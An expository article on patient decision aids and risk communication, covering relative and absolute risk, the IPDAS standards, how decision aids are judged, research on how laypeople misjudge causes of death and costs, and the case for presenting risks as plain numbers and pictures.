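# Decision tools that explain risks and trade-offs to non-experts

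## What a decision aid contains and how it is judged

A decision aid is a leaflet, video, website or computer program that sets out a decision, its options and their likely outcomes, and helps the user weigh them. Most research on these tools comes from medicine, where a patient might have to decide, for example, whether to take a daily tablet that lowers the chance of a stroke over the next ten years from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100. Some people who take the tablet get muscle pain.

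### Four ways to state one benefit

Absolute risk is the chance that something happens to a person in a stated period. In this example, 4 in 100 people have a stroke over ten years without the tablet, and 3 in 100 have one with it. Relative risk is one of those chances divided by the other. Here it is 3/4 = 0.75, so the tablet cuts the risk by 25%. The absolute difference is 4% minus 3%, or one percentage point. The number needed to treat is 1 divided by that difference, 1/0.01 = 100, so a hundred people must take the tablet for ten years for one of them to avoid a stroke. Of the other ninety-nine, ninety-six would not have had a stroke anyway, and three would have one despite taking the tablet.

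All four figures describe the same drug, but the 25% leaves out how common strokes were to begin with. The same cut can be worth a great deal or almost nothing:

| Ten-year risk without the tablet | With the tablet | Relative cut | Absolute difference | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 25% | 10 percentage points | 10 |
| 4 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 25% | 1 percentage point | 100 |
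| 4 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 25% | 0.01 percentage points | 10,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to the side effect. Suppose 5 in 100 people get muscle pain with the tablet and 2 in 100 get it without. The trade-off is then that, for every 100 people who take the tablet, one avoids a stroke and three have muscle pain they would not otherwise have had.

Following all this takes numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Numeracy is a different skill from reading, so someone can read every word of a leaflet and still wrongly believe that the tablet prevents a stroke in 25 out of 100 people.

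### When the answer depends on the patient

Some patients will accept three cases of muscle pain to avoid one stroke, and others will not, and more medical knowledge does not settle it. A decision like this is preference-sensitive, meaning that the best option depends on what the person values. The idea goes back to the physician John Wennberg, who found that medical practice varied more than differences in disease rates could explain. *Dual equipoise shared decision making* (Elwyn, Frosch and Rollnick, 2009) describes the distinction he proposed between "effective" and preference-sensitive care. Effective care is supported by strong evidence, and every patient who needs it should get it. In preference-sensitive care, the evidence does not show that one option is best for everyone, and part of the variation arose because decisions followed local habit when they should have followed patients'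 own preferences.

Elwyn and colleagues use early breast cancer as an example of a choice suited to a decision aid. Mastectomy and breast-conserving surgery lead to roughly the same mortality, so the choice depends on how a woman feels about keeping the breast, about body image and sexuality, and about the chance of the cancer returning in the same place. They contrast this with an overweight lorry driver who smokes, has just learned that he has diabetes and cannot get his blood pressure down. His doctor is not neutral about what he should do, and they think he needs help changing his habits, which calls for a different kind of tool.

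The border is less clear than those two cases suggest. Elwyn and colleagues group keeping to medication for a long-term condition with the lorry driver's case. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, think the measures used to judge decision aids also suit a diabetic patient's choice about starting a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The stroke tablet falls roughly in the area where they disagree. For a health service with a million such patients, the tablet prevents ten thousand strokes, but each patient has one chance in a hundred of any benefit.

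### The parts of an aid

The most widely used list of what belongs in a medical decision aid comes from the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, a volunteer group of researchers, clinicians, patients and policy makers. *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, by Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026), gives the current criteria in three tiers: seven that a tool must meet to count as a decision aid, ten "essential" ones that guard against bias, and 54 "enhancing" ones that might improve it.

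*International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria for patient decision aids. To qualify, an aid must describe the health condition, state the decision, identify whom it is for, list the options, and describe their good and bad features. It must also either ask patients which features matter most to them or describe what it is like to live with the consequences. The essential tier has ten items, which include balance between the options, citations, a date and a plain statement of who funded the aid. Three of the ten apply only to screening tests.

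Probabilities appear only in the enhancing tier, so a booklet can qualify as a decision aid without giving any numbers. This seems odd for the stroke tablet, because "fewer strokes, some muscle pain" describes every row of the table above equally well. When developers do give probabilities, the standards recommend using numbers rather than words, specifying the group of people and the time period, using the same denominator for every option, and including pictures that show the people affected as part of the whole group.

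An aid also does not have to mention everything that could happen. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes how Jon Merz modelled the choice about carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a neck artery. Merz calculated how much learning about each side effect would change the expected value of a rational patient's choice. Only a few of the many possible side effects made any practical difference. Fischhoff concludes that physicians should hide nothing, but that their main duty is to make sure patients understand those few.

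Doing nothing may be the option that developers handle worst. IPDAS requires aids to include it wherever it is relevant, under names such as "wait and see". Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, took twenty aids at random from a public inventory and drew each decision as a tree. Twelve of them had branches that the text never discussed, and many offered only two options when there were more, grouping several courses of action under "do not take". For the stroke patient, "do not take the tablet" could mean a change of diet, a different drug, a reassessment in two years, or nothing at all, and each has its own risks.

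No item on the IPDAS list covers the price of an option to the patient, although a developer can list it among the option's bad features.

The exercise on values can be very simple. In the *Ottawa Personal Decision Guide for Two* (Stacey, O'Connor and Jacobsen, 2015), the user lists reasons to choose and to avoid each option and rates each reason from 0 to 5 by how much it matters. A patient whose father was disabled by a stroke might give "fewer strokes" a 5 and "muscle pain" a 1, and a keen runner might do the opposite. The user can also record who else is involved, which option they prefer and whether they are applying pressure. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, a review of trials, reports that 68% of the aids included an exercise on values and 77% let the reader compare the good and bad features of the options. Fewer than a quarter disclosed whether their authors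 or the authors' institutions stood to gain from what the reader chose.

Under IPDAS, patient decision aids do not advise people to choose one option over another. Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (2013) state this in *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*, but note that some of their own colleagues have asked whether an aid should ever nudge people toward an option.

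Similar tools exist outside medicine, usually under other names. Insurance websites estimate what each health plan would cost a household over a year. Investment funds carry risk ratings, and pension calculators show the range of incomes that a given rate of saving might produce. Labels on cars and refrigerators translate energy use into running costs, and online calculators let citizens put together a national energy mix and see the resulting emissions. *Risk and uncertainty communication*, a review of how people present statistical risks, covers gambling, weather forecasts, natural hazards and climate change. The choices these tools support often centre on money, and they are not always preference-sensitive, because one insurance plan can be worse than another in every respect, whatever the buyer wants.

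### Where the tools came from

Decision aids descend partly from decision analysis, a formal method in which an analyst lists the options, assigns a probability and a value to each possible outcome, and picks the option with the best average value. They also descend from research on how ordinary people perceive risk, which took shape in the 1970s. According to Fischhoff, a psychologist who worked in the field, one of its earliest findings was that experts and laypeople could agree on how many people a technology kills in an average year and still disagree about how risky it is, possibly because laypeople give more weight to the chance of a catastrophe. He divides the field's first twenty years into stages, each with a slogan. The first is "All we have to do is get the numbers right." The later stages are telling people the numbers, explaining the numbers, showing people that they are getting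 a good deal, and finally making them partners. Each stage builds on the skills of the earlier ones, and practitioners learned the limits of each through difficult experience.

Computer programs for patients arrived in the late 1980s. *A Review of Features in Internet Consumer Health Decision-support Tools* describes a team at Dartmouth Medical School whose work began with benign enlargement of the prostate. A man entered his age, the severity of his symptoms and his general health, and the computer looked up his chances of each outcome. Elwyn and colleagues trace the phrase "decision aid" to a 1998 article about hormone replacement therapy.

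Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the results of medical trials, published its first review of decision aids in 2003. The latest edition, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), covers 209 trials on 71 different decisions and reports large gains in knowledge. Also in 2003, researchers at a conference in Swansea, Wales, founded IPDAS (International Patient Decision Aid Standards), because hundreds of aids were in use or being developed and patients had no good way of telling which were reliable. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) gives a second reason. Evidence was emerging that aids could change what patients chose, with fewer hysterectomies and fewer operations for slipped discs, and a tool with that much influence could also spread biased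 information.

More than a hundred people from 14 countries voted on the original 74-item IPDAS checklist, and 202 people from 26 countries took part in the 2026 version. Washington State has certified aids against IPDAS criteria since 2016, and clinicians who use a certified aid get stronger legal protection.

### What counts as success

Sepucha and colleagues separate the quality of the decision-making process from the quality of the decision. They judge the process by whether the patient realised there was a choice, felt informed and talked to the doctor about goals. A good decision, in their sense, is one in which an informed patient gets the treatment that fits their goals. Researchers have turned these ideas into a handful of measures.

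Knowledge is the most straightforward outcome to measure. Researchers test it with factual questions rather than asking patients to rate their own knowledge. Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Improving?*, cite an early twenty-question test on prostate enlargement, which gave one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong one and zero for "not sure". Urology nurses averaged 14.8 and patients 5.6. Most research teams write their own test, so a ten-point gain in one trial may not equal a ten-point gain in another.

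Accurate risk perception is a narrower measure than knowledge. Researchers ask patients how many people in a hundred will have a stroke in ten years without the tablet. If the correct figure is four, an answer close to four counts as accurate. A patient can know what the tablet is for, what it does to muscles and how often to take it, and still overestimate the risk by answering forty.

Decisional conflict is how uninformed, unclear or unsure a person feels about a decision, as measured by a questionnaire. The short form in O'Connor's *Decisional Conflict Scale* (1993) has ten questions, such as whether the person knows the benefits of each option and whether anyone is pressuring them. "Yes" scores 0, "unsure" 2 and "no" 4, and the total is converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Five "yes" answers and five "unsure" answers give a score of 25. A score of 25 is associated with acting on a decision,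 and a score of 37.5 with putting it off.

The Decisional Conflict Scale measures feelings, and patients can feel informed without being informed. O'Connor found a correlation of only −0.16 between its scores and scores on knowledge tests. Timing also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a patient who has just heard of a second option has good reason to feel less sure than the day before. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* reports that most studies do not state at what point in the decision they took the score.

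Values congruence is the match between the option a person chooses and what that person, once informed, says matters most. Of the outcomes used to judge a decision aid, it comes closest to the aid's purpose and is the hardest to measure. The plan for a Dutch trial of bowel-cancer screening, *Implementation of population screening for colorectal cancer*, gives one workable method. People make an informed choice if they know the relevant facts and either favour the test and take it or dislike the idea and decline. Every other combination counts as uninformed. Other researchers have patients rate their goals and then calculate how well the ratings predict their choices.

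A common composite score combines knowledge, a feeling of clarity about values and a definite intention, but a patient could score well on all three while intending to choose an option that defeats their own goals. Perhaps because the match between choices and values is hard to measure, few trials measure it. Of the 49 trials that Trenaman and colleagues examined, 36 tested knowledge and 12 looked at whether choices fitted values.

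Patients' choices are easy to count but hard to interpret. If half as many patients take a tablet to prevent stroke after reading an aid, they may be acting on their own values for the first time, or the aid may have overemphasized the risk of muscle pain. The Cochrane reviewers therefore treat choice as a secondary outcome.

Regret is measured last, by asking patients some time afterwards whether the decision was right and whether they would make it again. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* distinguishes two sources of regret: self-blame for having decided badly, and the knowledge that another option would have turned out better. A patient who is among the three in a hundred who have a stroke despite taking the tablet may feel regret without having made a mistake. Sepucha and colleagues compare such decisions to bets, which should be judged by the odds rather than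 the result. For the same reason, they argue against grading aids by patients' later health. They add that patients disagree about what a good result is, and that some would give up a chance of longer survival to avoid the side effects of chemotherapy.

Since the measures capture different things, a tool can do well on one and badly on another. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* pooled 19 trials and found that men who used an aid knew more and felt slightly less conflicted, but the aids had no statistically significant effect on whether they went for screening or discussed it with a doctor. The evidence on knowledge and on screening was low quality. Taken at face value, these results show a failure only if the aids were meant to change behaviour, because a man can learn what the test can and cannot do and still want it.

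A leaflet that promised only to "cut your stroke risk by a quarter" might instead leave readers confident and keen to take the tablet, but wrong about what it would do for them. A doctor whose pay depends on screening rates will also judge the same aid differently from a patient who declines screening after careful thought.

Much of the disagreement over how to build these tools is about which results matter most. Some researchers want a tool to show clear numbers because they think most people can use a properly presented risk figure. Others think a correct figure can still mean nothing to the reader, and want the tool to convey its bottom-line meaning or let the user experience the likely outcomes in simulation. Those closest to decision analysis want the tool to present every option and help the user deliberately weigh each against their values. A fourth group wants the tool to recommend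 an option, since many people lack the time and training to work one out. Sceptics expect information in any format to have little effect, because people who understand a risk often make the same choices as before.

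## How people misjudge risks and costs

A patient who thinks their ten-year risk of a stroke is 40 in 100, when it is 4 in 100, can be corrected with one printed number. Other mistakes come from awkward units of measurement or from arithmetic that few people can do in their heads, and these need different remedies. Some judgements look wrong when compared with a table of death rates but may not be mistakes, and a tool designed to correct them would overrule the user.

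### Forty-one causes of death

The best-known measurements come from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They made 106 pairs from 41 causes of death for which the United States kept yearly statistics. The causes ranged from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone there, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000 people a year, and included broad groupings such as "all disease". For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. The participants were 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, a civic group whose members the researchers considered typical of the town's best-informed citizens.

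Most people could pick the deadlier cause when it killed at least twice as many people as the other. Students were right on 71% of the pairs and League members on 77%. But only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke over all accidents combined, although strokes killed 85% more people. On average, the students thought accidents were 25 times as deadly as strokes. Most students also chose botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, over lightning, which killed 52 times as many people. Even people who chose correctly could badly misjudge the ratio. Motor accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, but the students' average answer was 356 times. The median student's ratios were off by a factor of 22.5 and the median League member's by 17.6, so being well informed helped only a little.

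In a separate experiment, 74 other students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. The researchers gave one group a sense of scale by telling them that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year. Some of that group's estimates follow, averaged using the geometric mean, which keeps a few huge guesses from dominating.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Students' average estimate |
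|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found two biases in these answers. In the first, which they called the primary bias, people overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones. This group switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year.

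The secondary bias is that the students gave some causes of death much higher estimates than others that were equally common. The researchers measured this by fitting a curve to show how estimates generally rose with the true figures, then checking how far the estimate for each cause lay above or below the curve. The students estimated homicide deaths at less than half the true number, but their estimate was still 2.1 times what the curve predicted for a cause that common. Their estimate for diabetes was a third of the predicted figure. Popular summaries tend to omit that these students overestimated homicide only relative to their estimates for other causes.

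### What comes to mind

Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed much of this to availability, a rule of thumb that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1973. People judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples of it. The rule usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the example of earthquake insurance, which sells well just after an earthquake, then less as memories fade.

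News coverage seemed an obvious explanation for why people misjudge how common different causes of death are. The researchers counted the deaths reported in 184 days of the local newspaper. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. A follow-up study of two newspapers on opposite coasts found a similar imbalance, and a correlation of about 0.70 between the number of deaths each newspaper reported and the number people thought had occurred. Slovic and colleagues warn that this correlation does not prove that newspapers shape opinion, since editors may also print what readers already care about.

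Availability could also produce the primary bias, if people recall about as many examples of rare causes as of common ones. Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number, is another possible source. The researchers gave one group of students a starting figure of 50,000 and a second group 1,000, the number of Americans who died by electrocution each year. The second group's estimates were lower for 34 of the 41 causes.

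People also tend to underestimate what a page leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked what share of failures each branch accounted for. Students who saw the full diagram attributed 8% to "all other problems". Others saw a version with half the branches missing, which should have raised that share to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. These results make the undiscussed branches that Gheondea-Eladi found in medical decision aids look more serious, because readers are unlikely to think of a missing option themselves.

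Lichtenstein and colleagues also tried to correct the biases. They told 30 students that memorable and well-publicised deaths distort people's estimates, and asked them not to be influenced. These students did no better than 22 who had received no warning. The researchers then showed students the wrong answers that earlier participants had given and asked for better ones. Among students who also read an explanation of the bias, 54% of the new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52% among those who did not.

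The failure is understandable. Warning people that their sense of risk is distorted does not tell them by how much, and for a particular disease it may not even tell them in which direction. These participants needed the actual death rates, which a table would have given them. Lichtenstein and colleagues called for better public education and added that experts who rely on memory and common sense may have the same biases.

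### Bias or noise?

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, think many writers went too far in taking the 1978 results as proof that the public is hopeless at judging risk. As a typical example, they quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 2002 that people make "huge blunders" about which risks kill many and which kill few.

They repeated the study in Germany, using the same pairs of causes and German statistics. Their 45 students chose correctly 71% of the time, the same rate as the Oregon students. When the researchers predicted people's estimates from the true figures, the primary bias appeared again, with people overestimating rare causes and underestimating common ones. When they instead predicted the true figures from the estimates, the bias reversed. Causes that people thought were rare were more common than they had guessed, and causes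 that they thought were common were rarer.

Random error produces this pattern. Pupils who come top in one exam tend to do slightly worse in the next, and pupils who come top in the second tend to have done slightly worse in the first, even though nobody's ability has changed. Similarly, causes of death with very high or very low death tolls usually get less extreme guesses, and causes with very high or very low guesses usually have less extreme death tolls. Hertwig and colleagues acknowledge that random error does not explain everything, because the two sets of results are not perfect mirror images. They suggest that some of the difference may come from a reluctance to write down very large numbers.

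Readers who have the wrong figure need the right one whether their errors are systematic or random, but the type of error affects how a tool should supply it. If the errors are mostly random, readers of the same leaflet will be wrong in different directions, and a general message such as "this is rarer than you think" will mislead some of them. Giving the actual number works for all of them.

Hertwig and colleagues also tested where people's estimates come from. Two explanations predicted the estimates about equally well. One is that people count the deaths they can remember among their family, friends and acquaintances. The other is that they have a roughly accurate sense of how often things happen, but their estimates are pulled towards the average. How often the German press mentioned each cause of death predicted people's judgements less well, except for cancers. A person's own circle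 is a fairly good guide to the bigger risks. Across the 41 causes, the number of deaths that people recalled from their circles had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the national figures. Personal recall is much less useful for uncommon diseases. In a test on particular cancers and infections, participants recalled more cases of one disease than the other in only 24% of pairs, largely because many could not recall anyone who had had either.

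*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) examines the secondary bias, in particular the popular claim that people overestimate dramatic deaths because the media dwell on them. The 1978 study had not tested this claim statistically. Pachur classified 22 causes of death as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, left two out, and separately asked 250 Americans to rate how dramatic each cause was. He then compared how the causes ranked by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates. Three data sets included all three measures: the American one from 1978, the German one, and a Swiss one from Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), which tested availability against a rival theory that people judge risks by how they feel about them.

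In all three countries, the media gave dramatic deaths more prominence than their numbers warranted, though for Germany the evidence was weak on one of the two measures of drama. People's estimates showed the same bias only in the 1978 data. Pachur measures the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect. It was about 8 for the 1978 estimates. For the German and the Swiss estimates it was about 0.2, so those data fit "no effect" nearly five times better. With the three combined, the odds were about seven to one against any difference between dramatic and undramatic causes.

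That is strong reason to doubt the textbook story, but it does not show that the story is false. When Pachur added eight more sets of estimates, collected without any measure of media coverage, the combined Bayes factors became inconclusive, and one of the two analyses still showed a slight lean towards dramatic causes. Comparing ranks also misses some errors. If everyone doubled their estimate for drowning but it stayed below the estimate for the next cause on the list, the ranking would not change. Probably the effect is small, if it exists, and the argument has relied too heavily on one old dataset. Pachur concludes that more proportionate news coverage would do little to improve people's estimates, since their errors may simply reflect a lack of information.

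Some of the apparent ignorance also depends on how the question is asked. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked people how deadly various conditions were, using four mathematically equivalent questions. For influenza, Slovic and colleagues report that people who estimated the deaths per 100,000 cases said 393 on average. Others were told that 80 million Americans caught influenza in a normal year, and they estimated 4,800 deaths on average, or 6 per 100,000. Yet people ranked the conditions in a similar order whichever question they answered, and that order was fairly close to the official one. People seem to know roughly which dangers are greater but have only a weak sense of the numbers, which may be why the format of a printed risk can change how large it looks.

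### Dread and the unknown

Experts and laypeople disagreed early on about the risks of technologies whose death tolls were not in dispute, which suggested that laypeople meant more by "risk" than a number of deaths. Paul Slovic and his collaborators used a method known as the psychometric approach to find out what else they meant. *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic's summary for a wide scientific readership, presents the approach as a way for policy makers to understand and anticipate how the public responds to hazards.

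In this method, people first rate the overall riskiness of a long list of hazards, 30 in the early studies, including nuclear power, X-rays and motor vehicles. They then rate each hazard on characteristics such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it kills many people at once, whether it is new, and whether they dread it. Finally, the researchers use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to condense characteristics that rise and fall together into a few underlying dimensions. The two that stood out were dread and unfamiliarity. Dread combines fear with lack of control, catastrophe and death. Unfamiliarity covers hazards that are new, poorly understood, hard to observe or slow to cause harm.

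In one study, three things predicted laypeople's judgements of risk almost perfectly: how much they dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Of the three, dread mattered most. Experts' judgements were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics in the study.

Nuclear power was the extreme case, with laypeople rating its risks as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic and dreadful. They did not see medical X-rays this way, although Slovic and colleagues describe the risks of the two technologies as similar and note that people often underestimate the danger of X-rays. The researchers suspect that people still associate nuclear power with nuclear weapons.

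### Are these judgements errors?

One view is that lay judgements of risk differ from death rates because the public is mistaken and needs educating. Another view, which draws on different evidence, is that laypeople are considering things that death rates don't measure.

The 1978 experiments support the first view. The instructions asked only which cause killed more people, so someone who chose accidents over strokes, which killed nearly twice as many, was wrong even if accidents are more frightening. People were also far too sure of their answers, which a theory about values can't explain. In a follow-up, participants gave the odds that they had chosen the right cause in each pair. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. Thirty per cent of them gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicides outnumbered suicides, which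 was false.

The second view better explains attitudes to nuclear power and X-rays. Slovic and colleagues list influences on people's attitudes to a hazard that statistical summaries omit. These include whether exposure is voluntary, whether people can control the hazard, whether it threatens future generations, and whether those who bear the risk share in the benefits. A villager who objects to a waste store because the electricity goes to a distant city has not miscalculated the risk. Distrusting official figures can also be reasonable. The official reviewers of a large American study of reactor safety concluded that it had understated its margins of error, but they could not say by how much.

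Some judgments of risk combine a forecast with dread. Opponents of nuclear power told researchers that they expected a serious reactor accident in their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. That forecast can be wrong, and it may be partly a cause of their dread or partly a result of it. Slovic and colleagues decline to say which side judged the overall risk more accurately. Vivid images can inflate public fear, but experts can also overlook ways for a system to fail, as the mechanics did with the car.

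A tool can ask separately how likely a person thinks an outcome is and how bad they think it would be. A patient who thinks her risk of a stroke is 40 in 100, when it is 4 in 100, needs the correct figure. But if she knows that a tablet lowers her risk from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100, and takes it because the thought of losing her speech horrifies her, she needs no correction. Dread based on a false figure is harder to handle. The tool should give the correct figure and check whether she still feels the dread. If she does, the tool should treat it as part of what she values.

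People who learn about a rare hazard only through their own experience tend to give it too little weight. For example, Slovic and colleagues put the chance of dying on a single car trip at about 1 in 3.5 million, which makes wearing a seat belt look pointless. But over fifty years a person makes some 40,000 trips, and the chance of dying on one of them is about 1 in 100. The chance of at least one disabling injury is about 1 in 3. Few drivers could work out these lifetime risks unaided, so it helps to do the calculation for them. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered a single trip, but the researchers did not know whether this would change their seat belt use.

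### Energy use

It is easier to tell when people misjudge costs than when they misjudge dangers, because a person's values can rarely justify a wrong estimate of a fuel bill. Households misjudge many kinds of cost, including the yearly cost of a health plan, but researchers have studied energy costs especially closely.

In *Public perceptions of energy consumption and savings* (2010), Attari, DeKay and colleagues surveyed 505 people online. They told participants that a 100-watt light bulb uses 100 units of energy in an hour, then asked how much energy various appliances use and how much certain changes would save. Across 15 activities, participants underestimated energy use and savings by a factor of about 2.8 on average. Their estimates were slightly too high for low-energy activities and far too low for high-energy ones.

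As with causes of death, people's guesses covered a much narrower range than the true values, so some of this pattern may again be noise. But noise alone would not make the average estimate so low. Frederick, Meyer and Mochon argued in a published reply in 2011 that the reference bulb was partly responsible, because it gave people a small number to start from. The electrocution figure had the same effect on the Oregon students. The factor of 2.8 therefore reflects this questionnaire as much as it reflects people in general. The narrow range of guesses is probably the more reliable finding.

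A squeezed range of estimates distorts choices more than a uniform underestimate does, because it makes small savings look nearly as good as large ones. If people underestimated everything by the same factor, they would still know which appliance to replace first. A 3,000-watt clothes dryer uses as much energy in one hour as a 100-watt bulb does in 30 hours, and someone who thinks it uses only three or four times as much as the bulb will worry too much about the lights. When asked for the most effective thing they could do to save energy, most of Attari's participants named cutting back, such as switching off lights or driving less, rather than buying more efficient equipment.

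The main remedy for this error is to supply the missing information. People can't see how much electricity an appliance uses, and most bills give one total for the whole house. A label with the yearly running cost gives people a figure for each appliance in a familiar unit. That figure has to be based on a typical pattern of use, because the actual cost depends on how often the household runs the appliance.

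### Miles per gallon

American car buyers do have the relevant fact, but in a form that misleads them. Suppose a family drives two cars 10,000 miles a year each. It can replace one that does 10 miles per gallon with one that does 20, or replace one that does 25 with one that does 50. The second exchange looks better, since it gains 25 miles per gallon and the other gains only 10. The fuel used is the distance divided by the miles per gallon:

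| Exchange | Fuel before | Fuel after | Gallons saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 mpg | 1,000 gallons | 500 gallons | 500 |
| 25 to 50 mpg | 400 gallons | 200 gallons | 200 |
| 10 to 11 mpg | 1,000 gallons | 909 gallons | 91 |
| 34 to 50 mpg | 294 gallons | 200 gallons | 94 |

Both of the first two exchanges halve the fuel a car uses, but the one that starts at 1,000 gallons saves 500, while the one that starts at 400 saves 200. Going from *a* to *b* miles per gallon over a distance *D* saves *D*(1/*a* − 1/*b*) gallons, so the same gain in miles per gallon saves less fuel the more efficient the old car was. For a very inefficient car, a gain of one mile per gallon can save almost as much fuel as a gain of sixteen for a more efficient car.

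Richard Larrick and Jack Soll named this the MPG illusion in a 2008 article. They found that people tend to treat equal gains in miles per gallon as equal fuel savings, and that more people picked the exchange that saved more fuel when they saw gallons per 100 miles. In that unit, the first two exchanges in the table become 10 to 5 and 4 to 2, so subtracting shows which saves more fuel. European labels use litres per 100 kilometres, and American ones now show gallons per 100 miles beside miles per gallon.

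Changing the unit is enough to correct this error because the buyers' reasoning was sound. They subtracted, which works for quantities of fuel but not for miles per gallon. The illusion does not affect buyers who only want the more economical of two cars, because a car that does 50 miles per gallon uses less fuel than one that does 25, whatever the unit. It matters when buyers have to decide how much the difference is worth. With the new unit, they must still multiply by the miles driven and the price of fuel to work out the savings.

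### Compound growth

People who assume that savings and debts grow by the same amount each year underestimate them, and changing the unit does not correct this error. An account that starts with 1,000 dollars and grows by 7% a year earns 70 dollars in the first year. Someone who expects another 70 dollars every year after that would predict 30 × 70 = 2,100 dollars of interest over thirty years, for a total of 3,100. But each year's 7% also applies to the interest already earned, so the balance is multiplied by 1.07 thirty times and reaches 1,000 × 1.07³⁰, or about 7,600 dollars.

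Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate compound growth by treating it as closer to a straight line than it is. It also leads people to underestimate the cost of fees and of waiting to save. At 7% a year, 1,000 dollars grows to about 7,600 dollars in 30 years. A saver who starts ten years later has only about 3,900 dollars by the same date. A yearly charge of one percentage point cuts growth to 6% and the final sum to about 5,700 dollars. The charge therefore costs nearly 1,900 dollars, while straight-line thinking puts it at 300. Debts grow in the same way. A debt of 1,000 dollars left unpaid at 20% a year reaches about 6,200 dollars after ten years, compared with 3,000 if it grew in a straight line.

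In a 2009 study of American survey data, Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found that households that underestimated compound interest more severely borrowed more and saved less, even after accounting for many other differences between them. This is a correlation, and something the survey did not measure could explain both the underestimation and the behavior. Still, people who underestimate what savings earn and what debt costs have reason to save less and borrow more.

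The saver knows the sum, the rate and the number of years but hasn't done the multiplication, so a tool should do it and show the result in money. A rule of thumb helps a little: dividing 72 by the yearly percentage gives roughly the number of years that money takes to double, about ten at 7%. The rule gets awkward when a saver adds money every month or a borrower makes partial repayments, but a calculator can handle both cases. Its result depends on the rate its designer assumes. Over 30 years, 1,000 dollars grows to about 7,600 at 7% but only about 4,300 at 5%.

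## The case for plain numbers and pictures

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that much apparently bad reasoning about medical risk, like the MPG illusion, comes from figures that are presented unhelpfully. Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues (2007) argue in *Helping doctors and patients make sense of health statistics* that patients, doctors, journalists and politicians often misunderstand health statistics, largely because of how people present them. For example, the statement that mammography screening cuts the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25% means that three women in every 1,000 die of it instead of four. In an article for general readers, Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues add that opaque figures wrongly suggest big benefits and small harms, and make it easier for others to exploit people's hopes and fears.

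If they are right, the problem can be fixed cheaply by reprinting leaflets, without the decades of schooling it takes to raise a country's numeracy. It also follows that designers should only supply usable figures, since readers who have them can decide for themselves. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, a Cambridge group chaired by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, took this position. Its first rule for communicators was "Inform, not persuade". The Communication Initiative, a website for people who work in public communication, summarises the centre's aim as helping people understand what is known without leading them to a particular decision.

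### The techniques and the errors they prevent

IPDAS has turned much of this thinking into detailed advice. It asked nine experts on risk communication, including Gigerenzer's co-author Wolfgang Gaissmaier, to review how decision aids should present probabilities, and they made 35 recommendations in two papers. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues) covers the basics. *Current challenges when using numbers in patient decision aids* (Trevena, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) covers treatment effects, pictures and online calculators.

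The simplest advice is to say whom a percentage refers to. Bonner and colleagues describe a woman taking fluoxetine for mild depression whose doctor tells her she has a "30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem". She might conclude that something will go wrong in 30% of her sexual encounters. The doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients who take the drug develop a sexual problem, and saying so takes only a few more words.

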